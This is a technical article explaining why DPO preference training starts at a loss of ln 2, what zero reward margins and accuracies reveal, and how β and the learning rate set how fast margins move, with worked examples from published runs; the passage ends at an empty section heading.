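# When preference training stays at a loss of ln 2: zero reward margins and what they say about the data

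## How training on preference pairs works and why the loss starts at ln 2

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, when the model can already continue text and follow instructions. Developers then adjust it using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the one judged better labelled chosen and the other rejected. People sometimes supply the labels, but in most of the datasets now popular, another language model does. The best-known method for training directly on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert counts Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO, and judges that it leads to a good model, though not the best one.

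In a DPO run, the loss, which is the number that training lowers, normally starts at ln 2 (about 0.693) whatever the model and dataset. It usually then falls, but sometimes it stays at about 0.693 until the run ends, and the reward margins in the log stay near zero too. Such a run is an ln 2 plateau. Whether it means that the model has nothing to learn from preference data depends on what the loss and the margins measure.

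### From a choice between two answers to a loss

Both numbers come from the Bradley-Terry model, a simple account of how people choose between two things. It assigns each answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depend on the two rewards:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DPO relies on this property.

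Before DPO, developers used the Bradley-Terry model to train a separate reward model, a network that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a score. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. Call the model in training the policy, and write π(y) for the probability it gives to answer y for a given prompt. The reference model, written ref(y), is normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. Reinforcement learning maximises

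average reward − β × KL(π, ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from a known result, the exact solution of that maximisation. With a little algebra the whole expression becomes a KL divergence between the policy and one particular target distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy π* is the target itself:

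π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The reference model's probability for each answer goes up or down according to the reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z

and Z is the same for both answers to one prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, Z drops out. What remains is a probability, built entirely from quantities a computer can evaluate, that the chosen answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π* and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss for the pair:

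loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − β ln(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)) )

The loss of a batch is the average over its pairs.

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The margin, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is −ln σ(m).

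Lambert's code groups the same four log-probabilities differently. The policy gap is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the policy, and the reference gap is the same difference under the reference model. Δ is the policy gap minus the reference gap, and m = βΔ. The margin therefore measures how much the policy gap has changed since the start of training, scaled by β. It does not measure how good the chosen answer is, or even which of the two answers the model is more likely to write.

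### The first step in numbers

Take a pair with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so long answers score low. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer −140 and the rejected one −60, a reference gap of −80. At the first step the policy is the same network with the same weights, and it too returns −140 and −60. So:

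- Δ = −80 − (−80) = 0
- m = 0.1 × 0 = 0, with β at 0.1
- σ(0) = 0.5
- loss = −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.6931

Swapping the two labels changes both the reference gap and the policy's gap to +80, so the loss is still ln 2. It would also be ln 2 if both answers were random characters. Changing β has no effect because β multiplies zero. The first loss reading therefore follows from the formula and carries no information about the data.

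The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update to the weights, is another matter. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive it as

−β × σ(−m) × ( gradient of ln π(y⁺) − gradient of ln π(y⁻) )

The factor σ(−m) gives more weight to pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly. It approaches 1 when the margin is large and negative, and 0 when it is large and positive. At the first step it is 0.5 for every pair, so with β = 0.1 the difference in the final brackets is multiplied by 0.05. That difference depends on the data and is generally not zero for two distinct answers, so a run at exactly ln 2 can still have a usable gradient.

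If the next update moves the chosen answer from −140 to −139 and the rejected one from −60 to −61, the policy's gap becomes −78, so Δ = 2, m = 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. The policy still assigns the rejected answer a log-probability 78 units higher than the chosen one's, but the margin is positive, so the pair counts as correctly ordered in the log.

All this assumes that the policy and reference start out identical. They do by default in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, TRL uses the initial policy as the reference if the user doesn't supply one. TRL also turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would otherwise make two copies of the same model give different outputs. If the user supplies a different reference model, the first loss can be well above or below ln 2.

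### What the log shows

TRL logs averages every ten steps by default, so the first logged loss already reflects several updates and may differ slightly from 0.6931. Hugging Face defines the main columns as follows.

- `loss` is the average DPO loss since the previous line.
- `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers.
- `rewards/margins` is the average margin.
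- `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward.
- `grad_norm` is the length of the gradient vector before clipping, the step that caps very large gradients (at 1.0 by default).

Accuracy does not count ties as wins, so it is 0 when all margins are exactly zero. Tiny rounding differences between the two models can break the ties at random and move the accuracy towards 0.5. Either value is normal at the very beginning of training. The gradient norm is the only one of these columns that the implicit rewards do not determine, so it is useful when all the others are flat.

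For comparison, training worked for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-rated answers, in batches of 64 pairs. Its model card gives measurements on held-out pairs, and the row for step 0 follows from the formula.

| Step | Loss | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
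| 0 | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ties |
| 100 | 0.6787 | 0.0452 | 0.0120 | 0.0332 | 0.699 |
| 200 | 0.6151 | −0.2303 | −0.5020 | 0.2717 | 0.699 |
| 500 | 0.5679 | −0.7215 | −1.2405 | 0.5189 | 0.727 |
| End | 0.5473 | −0.8609 | −1.5251 | 0.6641 | 0.742 |

At step 100, a tenth of the way through the run, the loss had moved by less than 0.015, but the policy already ordered 70% of the held-out pairs correctly. Someone looking only at the loss could have thought the run was stuck. Accuracy then rose by only about four more points while the average margin grew twentyfold. The slow start was partly deliberate, because the learning rate climbed from zero and had only just reached its peak at step 100.

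The card does not list β, but it can be calculated from the average log-probabilities and rewards reported there. Between step 100 and the end, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 90.6 and their implicit reward fell by 0.906, so β was 0.01. The margin of 0.0332 at step 100 therefore corresponds to a Δ of about 3.3. At TRL's default β of 0.1, the same Δ would give a margin of 0.33. Margins from runs with different β are comparable only after dividing each by its β, and a margin may look like zero even when the model has changed.

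The loss falls much faster in WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics*, a chapter of an online course that applies DPO to a model with half a billion parameters. In its sample log, the loss is 0.6821 at step 5, 0.5987 at step 15 and 0.2103 at step 45, by which time accuracy is 0.92. WalkingLabs warns that a loss that drops very quickly towards zero suggests the model is memorising its pairs. The speed depends on the learning rate, β and the data, so no fixed number of steps separates a slow run from a stuck one.

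In the Zephyr run, the chosen answers ended up far less likely than at the start, but the margin grew because the rejected answers fell further. Hugging Face describes this as the typical way DPO widens the margin in practice, so WalkingLabs is too strict when it also treats a falling chosen reward as a warning sign. For a loss stuck near 0.69, WalkingLabs gives two likely causes in a single entry: a learning rate that is too low, and problems with the data. These call for opposite responses, and you can't distinguish them from the loss column alone.

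### Where related losses start

Several other losses can be used to train on the same pairs, and their values at zero reward margin differ. In the table, ε is the assumed share of wrong labels and γ is a target margin that the user sets.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(βΔ) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| DPO with label smoothing | −(1 − ε) ln σ(βΔ) − ε ln σ(−βΔ) | ln 2 for every ε |
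| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | (1/(2β))², which is 25 for β = 0.1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | 1 |
| SimPO | −ln σ(β × gap in log-probability per token − γ) | varies with the model and data |
| Separate reward model | −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻) | near ln 2 |

Label smoothing softens DPO for datasets with some wrong labels. The table shows the version used in PyTorch code for the loss, also known as conservative DPO. At zero margin, both logarithms equal −ln 2 and their weights add up to one, so ε doesn't change the starting value. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the `label_smoothing` setting switches on conservative DPO, but in the current version it applies to two other losses, Robust DPO and EXO. Robust DPO also starts at ln 2.

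IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces the sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed target, so the policy has no incentive to widen the gap beyond that target. Its starting value depends strongly on β and would be 2,500 at the Zephyr run's 0.01. Lambert advises judging an IPO run by its accuracy and margins, since its raw loss is on a different scale from DPO's. The hinge loss starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero at Δ = 1/β. A run that has not moved therefore stays at 25 under IPO with β = 0.1, or at 1 under the hinge loss, and a search for 0.693 would miss it.

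SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) has no reference model, so there are no reference log-probabilities to cancel the policy's at the first step. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. If these are −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the number inside the sigmoid is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and the loss starts at 1.04. A SimPO run can also show a loss of 0.69, but for a single pair that value means the scaled gap has reached the target γ, not that the policy hasn't moved. TRL can also add DPO to other losses with chosen weights, and the total then has its own starting value.

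A separate reward model starts near ln 2 for a slightly different reason. Developers usually build it by adding one new layer, the scoring head, to a language model. This layer turns the network's internal state into a single number, and its weights start out random or zero. With zero weights, every answer scores 0 and the loss is exactly ln 2. If the weights are small random values, the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one about half the time, and the random score differences raise the average loss slightly. A typical difference of 0.4 adds about 0.02, so the first reading is near 0.71.

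## What a loss of ln 2 says about single examples

At the first step of a DPO run, every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Later, the logged loss is an average over pairs whose margins may have moved in different directions, and many combinations of margins give an average loss of 0.693. The log also includes the average margin, and the two averages together rule out most of these combinations.

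### Two parts of the loss

The loss of a pair with margin m is −ln σ(m), or ln(1 + exp(−m)). Taking the factor exp(−m/2) out of the bracket gives

ln(1 + exp(−m)) = −m/2 + ln(exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2)) = ln 2 − m/2 + ln cosh(m/2)

where cosh(x), the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Averaging over all pairs gives

average loss = ln 2 − (average margin)/2 + average of ln cosh(m/2)

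We call the last term the spread term. Since cosh is 1 at zero and larger everywhere else, a pair with zero margin adds nothing to this term, and a pair with any other margin, positive or negative, adds a positive amount. For small margins the amount is about m²/8. At m = 1 this approximation gives 0.125, and the exact value is 0.120. For large margins the amount approaches |m|/2 − ln 2.

*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) proves that many losses for two-way classification split this way, into a part proportional to the margin and a part that does not depend on the labels. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) gives the same split for the expected loss over a distribution of examples. In DPO, swapping the two labels of a pair turns m into −m and leaves the spread term unchanged, so for a given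 policy the labels affect the average loss only through the average margin. The spread term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on these pairs, in either direction.

If the average loss is exactly ln 2 and the average margin is exactly zero, the spread term is also zero. No pair can contribute a negative amount to that term, so every margin must be zero. A loss of ln 2 alone shows only that the average margin is twice the spread term, so the average margin is positive unless every margin is zero. A negative average margin always puts the loss above ln 2.

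The squared loss in IPO allows the same inference. With β = 0.1, its average is 25 − 10 × (average Δ) + (average Δ²), so a loss of 25 with an average Δ of zero means that every Δ is zero. The hinge loss doesn't split in this way, as Patrini and colleagues point out. It is linear for margins below 1, so margins of +0.9 and −0.9 give an average loss of 1, its starting value, with an average margin of zero. The hinge loss can therefore stay at 1 while individual margins change in ways that would show up in the DPO loss.

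### Three worked cases

The first two cases need only two pairs each. The top row of the table is an untrained policy.

| Margins | Average margin | Spread term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.813 |
| +1 and −0.6545 | 0.173 | 0.086 | 0.693 |

If two pairs have margins of +1 and −1, the average margin is zero, as it is for an untrained policy, but the average loss is well above ln 2. This is because the loss curve is convex, so a margin of −1 raises a pair's loss by 0.62, while a margin of +1 lowers it by only 0.38. If the second margin is −0.6545 instead, the increase and decrease cancel, and the average loss is ln 2 to four decimals. Both margins still differ from zero, and their average of 0.173 shows that the policy has changed.

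The third case is closer to what a real log looks like. Suppose it shows a loss of 0.6950 and an average margin of 0.01. The spread term is then

0.6950 − 0.6931 + 0.0050 = 0.0069

and since it is about one eighth of the average m², the typical margin (the square root of the average m²) is √(8 × 0.0069), or about 0.23. That is over twenty times the average margin. At β = 0.1 it corresponds to a Δ of 2.3, so on a typical pair the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers has changed by a factor of ten. Some of the margins must be negative, because a pair with a positive margin has a loss below ln 2 and these alone could not average 0.6950.

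Rounding weakens such conclusions. If a log shows a loss of 0.69 and an average margin of 0.00, the typical margin can be as large as 0.19. With three decimals (0.693 and 0.000) the limit is 0.07, and with four it is 0.015. So it is safe to conclude that the margins are all zero only if the log has enough digits, and even with four decimals this means only that they are typically within 0.015 of zero. If β is very small, the model can change a lot even when the margins stay within a tight limit.

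The loss and the margin must also come from the same pairs. Hugging Face's card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, another Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback, lists a training loss of 0.6914 at step 1,400, with 0.5214 and 0.4655 on the neighbouring lines. The held-out loss at the same step is 0.5137, with an average margin of 1.49. The run was clearly learning, but its batches held 32 pairs, and a few difficult ones are enough to lift a single logged value to ln 2. Putting that training loss into the identity with the held-out margin would produce a meaningless number.

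### Held-out losses above ln 2

An unchanged copy of the reference model has a loss of exactly ln 2 on any set of pairs. Training lowers the loss below ln 2 on the training pairs, but it doesn't directly lower the loss on held-out pairs. The loss on held-out pairs exceeds ln 2 whenever the spread term is larger than half the average margin.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum had this problem and asked, *Why is my DPO validation loss not decreasing?* After 6,400 iterations, the training loss was 0.667 and the validation loss was 0.704. After 12,800 iterations, the training loss fell to 0.640, but the validation loss rose to 0.711. β isn't in the post, but we can calculate it from the validation lines. At the first check, the average reward margin between chosen and rejected answers is −0.01457 and the average Δ is −0.1457, so β is 0.1. The second check gives the same value. The identity then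 separates the excess over ln 2 into its two sources.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.7041 | 0.7111 |
| Excess over ln 2 | 0.0109 | 0.0180 |
| Part from the negative average margin | 0.0073 | 0.0083 |
| Spread term | 0.0036 | 0.0097 |
| Typical margin | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The average margin hardly changed between the checks. Almost all of the increase in loss came from the spread term, as the policy shifted its relative probabilities for the validation pairs more and more, in directions almost unrelated to the labels. So far, what it learned from the training pairs had not carried over to the validation pairs, but this was still the first of five planned passes over the data, and the learning rate was still rising.

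The identity doesn't help with the training lines of that log, because their reward difference of 0.92 and average Δ of 0.667 don't fit a β of 0.1.

A held-out loss can also rise above ln 2 while the average margin is large and positive. Hugging Face trained *zephyr-7b-beta* for three passes over its data, and the held-out loss fell to about 0.50 during the first pass before rising. At step 4,100, early in the third pass, it was 0.6922, almost the same as at the start, but the average held-out margin was 3.20 and the accuracy was 80%. The final held-out loss was 0.7496, with an average margin of 3.80.

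For example, if 80% of the pairs have a margin of +4.85 and 20% have a margin of −3.4, the average margin is 3.2 and the average loss is 0.693. The misordered 20% account for 99% of that loss, because a pair that the policy orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost no loss, while a pair misordered by a wide margin adds a loss roughly equal to the size of that margin. The real margins will have varied more than this. The reported averages may also be rough, since every accuracy in the card is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the reward columns describe only a few dozen pairs.

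The training loss at step 4,100 was 0.0119, so this run was clearly not stuck. But the held-out loss alone doesn't show whether a model has learned nothing or become overconfident.

### Zero margin and the model's own preference

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that a margin measures change relative to the reference, so the model may strongly prefer one answer to the other even when every margin is zero. In the forum log, for example, the gap on the validation pairs averaged 19.21 for the reference and 19.07 for the policy. The average margin was close to zero, but the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer was on average 19 units higher than for the rejected one. On the training pairs, the gaps were −38.1 for the reference and −37.4 for the policy. The loss was lower there, although the policy still assigned the rejected answers far higher probability on average.

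The reward accuracy in the log is different from ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy does not use the reference model.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how the two are connected. The policy ranks a pair correctly when its gap is at least zero. Since the policy's gap is the reference gap plus Δ, this requires Δ to be at least as large as minus the reference gap. Multiplying by β turns this into a condition on the margin, and so on the loss:

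the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if loss ≤ −ln σ(−β × reference gap)

For β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Reference gap | Highest loss at which the ranking is correct |
|---|---|
| +20 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| −10 | 0.313 |
| −20 | 0.127 |
| −40 | 0.018 |
| −80 | 0.0003 |

When a pair's loss is exactly ln 2, the policy ranks its two answers as the reference did. With a reference gap of +20, a pair can have a loss of 2 and the policy will still rank the chosen answer higher. The pair from the previous section, with a long chosen answer and a reference gap of −80, would need its loss to fall to 0.0003 before the policy ranked the chosen answer higher.

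Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference and the current policy ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in the margins came from pairs that the model had ranked correctly from the start.

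Four finished public models trained on preferences (Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, each with about 7 billion parameters) did no better, ranking only 40% to 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly. This is partly due to length, since the chosen answer is often the longer one. With log-probabilities averaged per token, the figures rise to 53% or 54%, still close to chance. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their Pythia runs, it rose together with the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred only while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the share of preferred answers fell.

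These models are old and mostly small, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with β at 0.01. The trained model ranked 55.9% of the held-out pairs correctly. The Zephyr run in the previous section used the same dataset and β but a different base model, and ended with a reward accuracy of 74%. Starting from a better reference helps only partly. A Llama 3 model that had gone through SimPO still gave a negative reference gap for about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

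Yuan and colleagues call the underlying problem premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the policy's gap has risen to −1. The margin is then 2, and the weight σ(−m) on this pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119, although the policy still prefers the rejected answer. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces a negative reference gap with zero. This raised ranking accuracy to 60.4%, and a judge preferred the HyPO model's answers in 56% of head-to-head comparisons. HyPO also makes a run start above ln 2. With β = 0.01, for example, a pair with a reference gap of −80 starts at a loss of 1.17. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO could amplify wrong labels where the reference model's ranking was correct.

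In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho describes the same weakness with a simpler loss, max(0, −m), which differs from the previous section's hinge loss, which starts at 1. This simpler loss reaches zero when the policy's gap equals the reference gap, so the reference gap is the target. If the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the target is negative, and the policy can meet it while still ranking the pair wrongly. When the reference ranks the pair correctly, the policy must keep at least the same distance between the two answers.

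Cho, one of Chen's co-authors, argues that almost no learning takes place when the policy starts as a copy of the reference, because the loss is already zero. This is true of the simplified loss. Cho also expects the original DPO loss to be "very close to zero" at the start, but it starts at ln 2, with a weight of one half on every pair. He further claims that learning happens mainly on pairs the reference already ranks correctly. This follows from his formula when the coefficient on the reference gap is larger than the one on the policy's gap. In standard DPO the two coefficients are equal, and wrongly ranked pairs start with the same weight as the others, though the policy has to change more to rank them correctly.

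### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

Whether DPO should be expected to correct such pairs at all depends on what it has in common with the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate reward model first. Under RLHF, the best policy's gap for a pair is

reference gap + (r⁺ − r⁻)/β

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. If the reference gap is negative enough, the second term can't make up for it, and even the best policy prefers the rejected answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this happens for no pair in the dataset. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, it happened for 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69.

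The "if and only if" is too strong. Chen and colleagues derived the optimum that DPO and RLHF share when the dataset records the true share α of raters who prefer the chosen answer:

best policy's gap = reference gap + ln(α/(1 − α))/β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, ln(α/(1 − α)) equals r⁺ − r⁻, so the two methods have the same optimum whether the reference gap is positive or negative. They diverge because most datasets contain a single label per pair. With one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no optimum at any finite gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds for either sign, and they attribute the divergence to DPO pushing the gap up without limit. But DPO does the same on pairs that meet their condition. The condition instead identifies the pairs that even a perfectly executed RLHF run would leave in the wrong order.

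The number of such pairs depends on how strong the preferences are assumed to be. An average reward term of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02, which in the Bradley-Terry model gives a 50.5% chance that a rater picks the chosen answer. That figure may reflect the scale of the reward scores more than the raters' opinions. If 75% of raters agreed, the term would be 11 instead of 0.20. Even then, ideal training would only raise a reference gap of −80 to −69, so the model would still rank that pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues treated unanimous votes as near-certain preferences and calculated that ideal training would bring the four public models to ranking accuracies above 90% for typical values of β.

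Yang and colleagues also write that the gradient is small when the reference gap is very negative. Every pair has the same weight at the first step, so this becomes true only later, once the margin has grown and the policy's gap is still below zero. In their DPO runs from deliberately damaged references, the share of pairs with a positive margin and a wrong ranking was necessarily zero at the start and rose as training began. It then fell as some pairs reached a correct ranking, but many stayed just short of one.

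### Preferences the model already has

In supervised training, a flat loss can mean that the model already behaves as the training data recommends, so there is little left to change. The loss there is minus the log-probability of the correct text. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) has a size of only 0.001.

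DPO works differently, and a choice between two single tokens is enough to show why. Let a be the chosen token and b the rejected one, with logits z_a and z_b. The log-probability of a is z_a minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability of b is z_b minus the same quantity, so the sum cancels:

Δ = (z_a − z_b) − (the same difference under the reference)

Raising z_a by one or lowering z_b by one raises Δ by one, and no other logit affects Δ. The gradient of the loss is therefore −βσ(−m) for z_a, +βσ(−m) for z_b and zero for all the rest. At zero margin the first two are −β/2 and +β/2, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns.

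The next table compares three references with β = 0.1, assuming that a and b share nearly all the probability. The last two columns show the result after training widens the difference between their logits by 1.

| Reference probability of a | Gradient size on z_a, supervised | Gradient size on z_a, DPO | DPO loss afterwards | Probability of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.9996 |
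| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.003 |

The DPO loss falls by the same amount in all three rows. In the first row, the model's behaviour barely changes, because it was already choosing *a* almost every time. Training on a preference the model already has therefore lowers the loss with little visible effect, rather than leaving it at ln 2.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, reach the same result for a whole dataset of single-token answers, such as "Yes" and "No" to a question about whether the model would make a certain statement. In their derivation, only the last layer of the network learns. How fast one pair's margin grows then depends on β, the current margins, which pairs share the same answers, and how similar the network's internal states are for the different prompts. The reference model's probabilities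 do not appear in the equation.

A real network can't change two logits without affecting the others, because it computes all of them from the same internal state. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) follows a single pair of one-token responses through training and finds that the chosen token's probability can fall while the gap widens. One term that lowers this probability is larger when the network stores similar vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. Another depends on the remaining tokens, especially likely ones whose vectors point in the same direction as the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. The margin still grows, but it is harder to tell what that growth means for the model's behaviour.

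With longer answers, the gradient does depend on the model's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the gradient for every logit at every position. Up to and including the first token where the two answers differ, both have the same preceding text, so the cancellation works as before and the two competing tokens receive the full −β/2 and +β/2. After that the contexts differ, and the gradient on the logit of each token in either answer has size β/2 × (1 − the token's probability). A chosen answer that the model would write anyway therefore contributes little after the first difference. A rejected answer that the model would almost never write contains at least some improbable tokens, and training pushes down the logit of each with nearly the full β/2. The gradient is close to zero at every position after the first difference only if the model is nearly certain of both continuations.

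A run can still stay at a loss of ln 2, because the gradients on the logits have to pass through the network to the weights, where the contributions of different positions and pairs can partly cancel. But confidence in the chosen answer does not prevent the model from learning. The experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest this, since DPO widened the margins mostly on pairs that the model had ranked correctly before training.

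The formula for the shared optimum leads to the same conclusion. The best Δ for a pair is ln(α/(1 − α))/β, which doesn't depend on the reference gap and is zero only when raters split evenly. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen answer and β is 0.1, the best Δ is 11, so a model that starts with a gap of +6.9, as in the first row of the table, should end up at +17.9. DPO treats the labels as evidence about how the model should differ from the reference, so the model has to widen the gap even when the reference already agrees with the labels.

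An existing preference does not explain a loss of ln 2 when the reference is dropped, either. In the reference-free loss that Yuan and colleagues use for comparison, −ln σ(β × policy gap), an existing preference shrinks the gradient but also makes the loss small. With β = 2 and a gap of +6.9, the loss is about 0.000001. A loss of ln 2 would mean that the model gives both answers the same probability. Similarly, a separate reward model has a low loss on pairs it has learned and a loss of ln 2 on pairs it scores equally.

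A model that has learned a preference can show a DPO loss of ln 2 in one situation, at the start of a second round of training. Suppose a developer trains a model on some pairs until the average margin is 2, then begins a new run with the trained model as both policy and reference. The reference gaps now include everything the model learned in the first round, so the loss starts at ln 2, as in any other run. If the developer had kept the original reference, most of those pairs would have started well below ln 2.

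## What decides how fast a margin leaves zero

Every margin in a DPO run normally starts at zero. How quickly it moves away depends on the learning rate, β, the optimiser and the network's response to the two answers. If these make the steps small enough, the logged loss can stay at 0.693 for the whole run even when the data and the code are sound.

### The first update

Training changes Δ by changing the network's weights. Let d be the gradient of Δ with respect to the trainable weights. Each entry of d is the rate at which Δ changes as one weight increases. The reference model never changes, so d is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's.

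At zero margin the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β/2, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(β/2) × d. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times this gradient, so the weights move by η × (β/2) × d. To find the effect on Δ, take the dot product of this move with d:

rise in Δ ≈ η × β/2 × J, where J = |d|²

J is the squared length of d. The margin is βΔ, so the first step raises it by η × β² × J/2. Near zero the loss falls by half the margin, or η × β² × J/4. β is squared because it scales the gradient and also converts Δ into a margin. Dividing β by 10 therefore divides the margin after the first step by 100.

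Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports measurements that put real numbers into this formula. The main runs train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences. They use plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 24 pairs. Early in training, d had a length of about 250 when averaged over a batch, so J was about 62,500. One step at the peak rate then has these effects on the average pair in the batch:

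| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss at Δ = 0 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Rise in Δ | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| Margin after the step | 0.0625 | 0.000625 |
| Loss after the step | 0.6624 | 0.6928 |

At β = 0.01, a log with three decimals would still show 0.693. If every later step lowered the loss as much as the first, it would take about 42 steps to reach 0.68. At β = 0.001, it would take over 4,000.

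Kruzhilov also checked the factor β/2 directly. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, the typical size of a gradient entry divided by β was 0.00823 at β = 0.0005, 0.00837 at β = 0.001 and 0.00822 at β = 0.002. The ratio stayed constant to within about 2% up to β = 0.01, a twentyfold range. This follows from the formula when all runs start from the same model, so the result mainly tests the implementation.

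The slope at zero depends on the loss. With conservative DPO's label smoothing it is −β(½ − ε), so assuming that 10% of labels are wrong makes the first step a fifth smaller. For IPO the slope is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first step larger. At β = 0.1 the IPO slope is 200 times the DPO slope, so under SGD a learning rate that works well for one can work badly for the other.

### After the first step

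As the margin grows, the weight σ(−m) falls below one half and progress slows. For a single pair with constant J, the margin after n steps satisfies

m + exp(m) − 1 = η × β² × J × n

A margin of 0.1 requires the right-hand side to reach 0.2, a margin of 1 requires 2.7, and a margin of 3 requires 22. The slowdown therefore starts only after the loss has clearly moved away from ln 2, so it can't explain a run whose loss stays there. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the same curve in other units.

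*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the policy's average gap over 100 training pairs in a long experiment with GPT-2 Medium. The gap was 11.7 after one epoch (a pass over the data), 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. It grew by about 0.43 per epoch over the first hundred epochs and by about 0.08 per epoch after that.

The equation assumes the pair is trained alone. In a batch of 24, the pair's own gradient is only one twenty-fourth of the update, and the other 23 pairs raise or lower its margin depending on whether their d vectors point the same way as its own. Xu and colleagues account for this with a single effective β, which was about a quarter to a half of the nominal value in their runs. They chose it to fit the results, so it shows that the curve has the right shape but doesn't predict how fast the margin will move in a new run.

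### Why Adam weakens the effect of β

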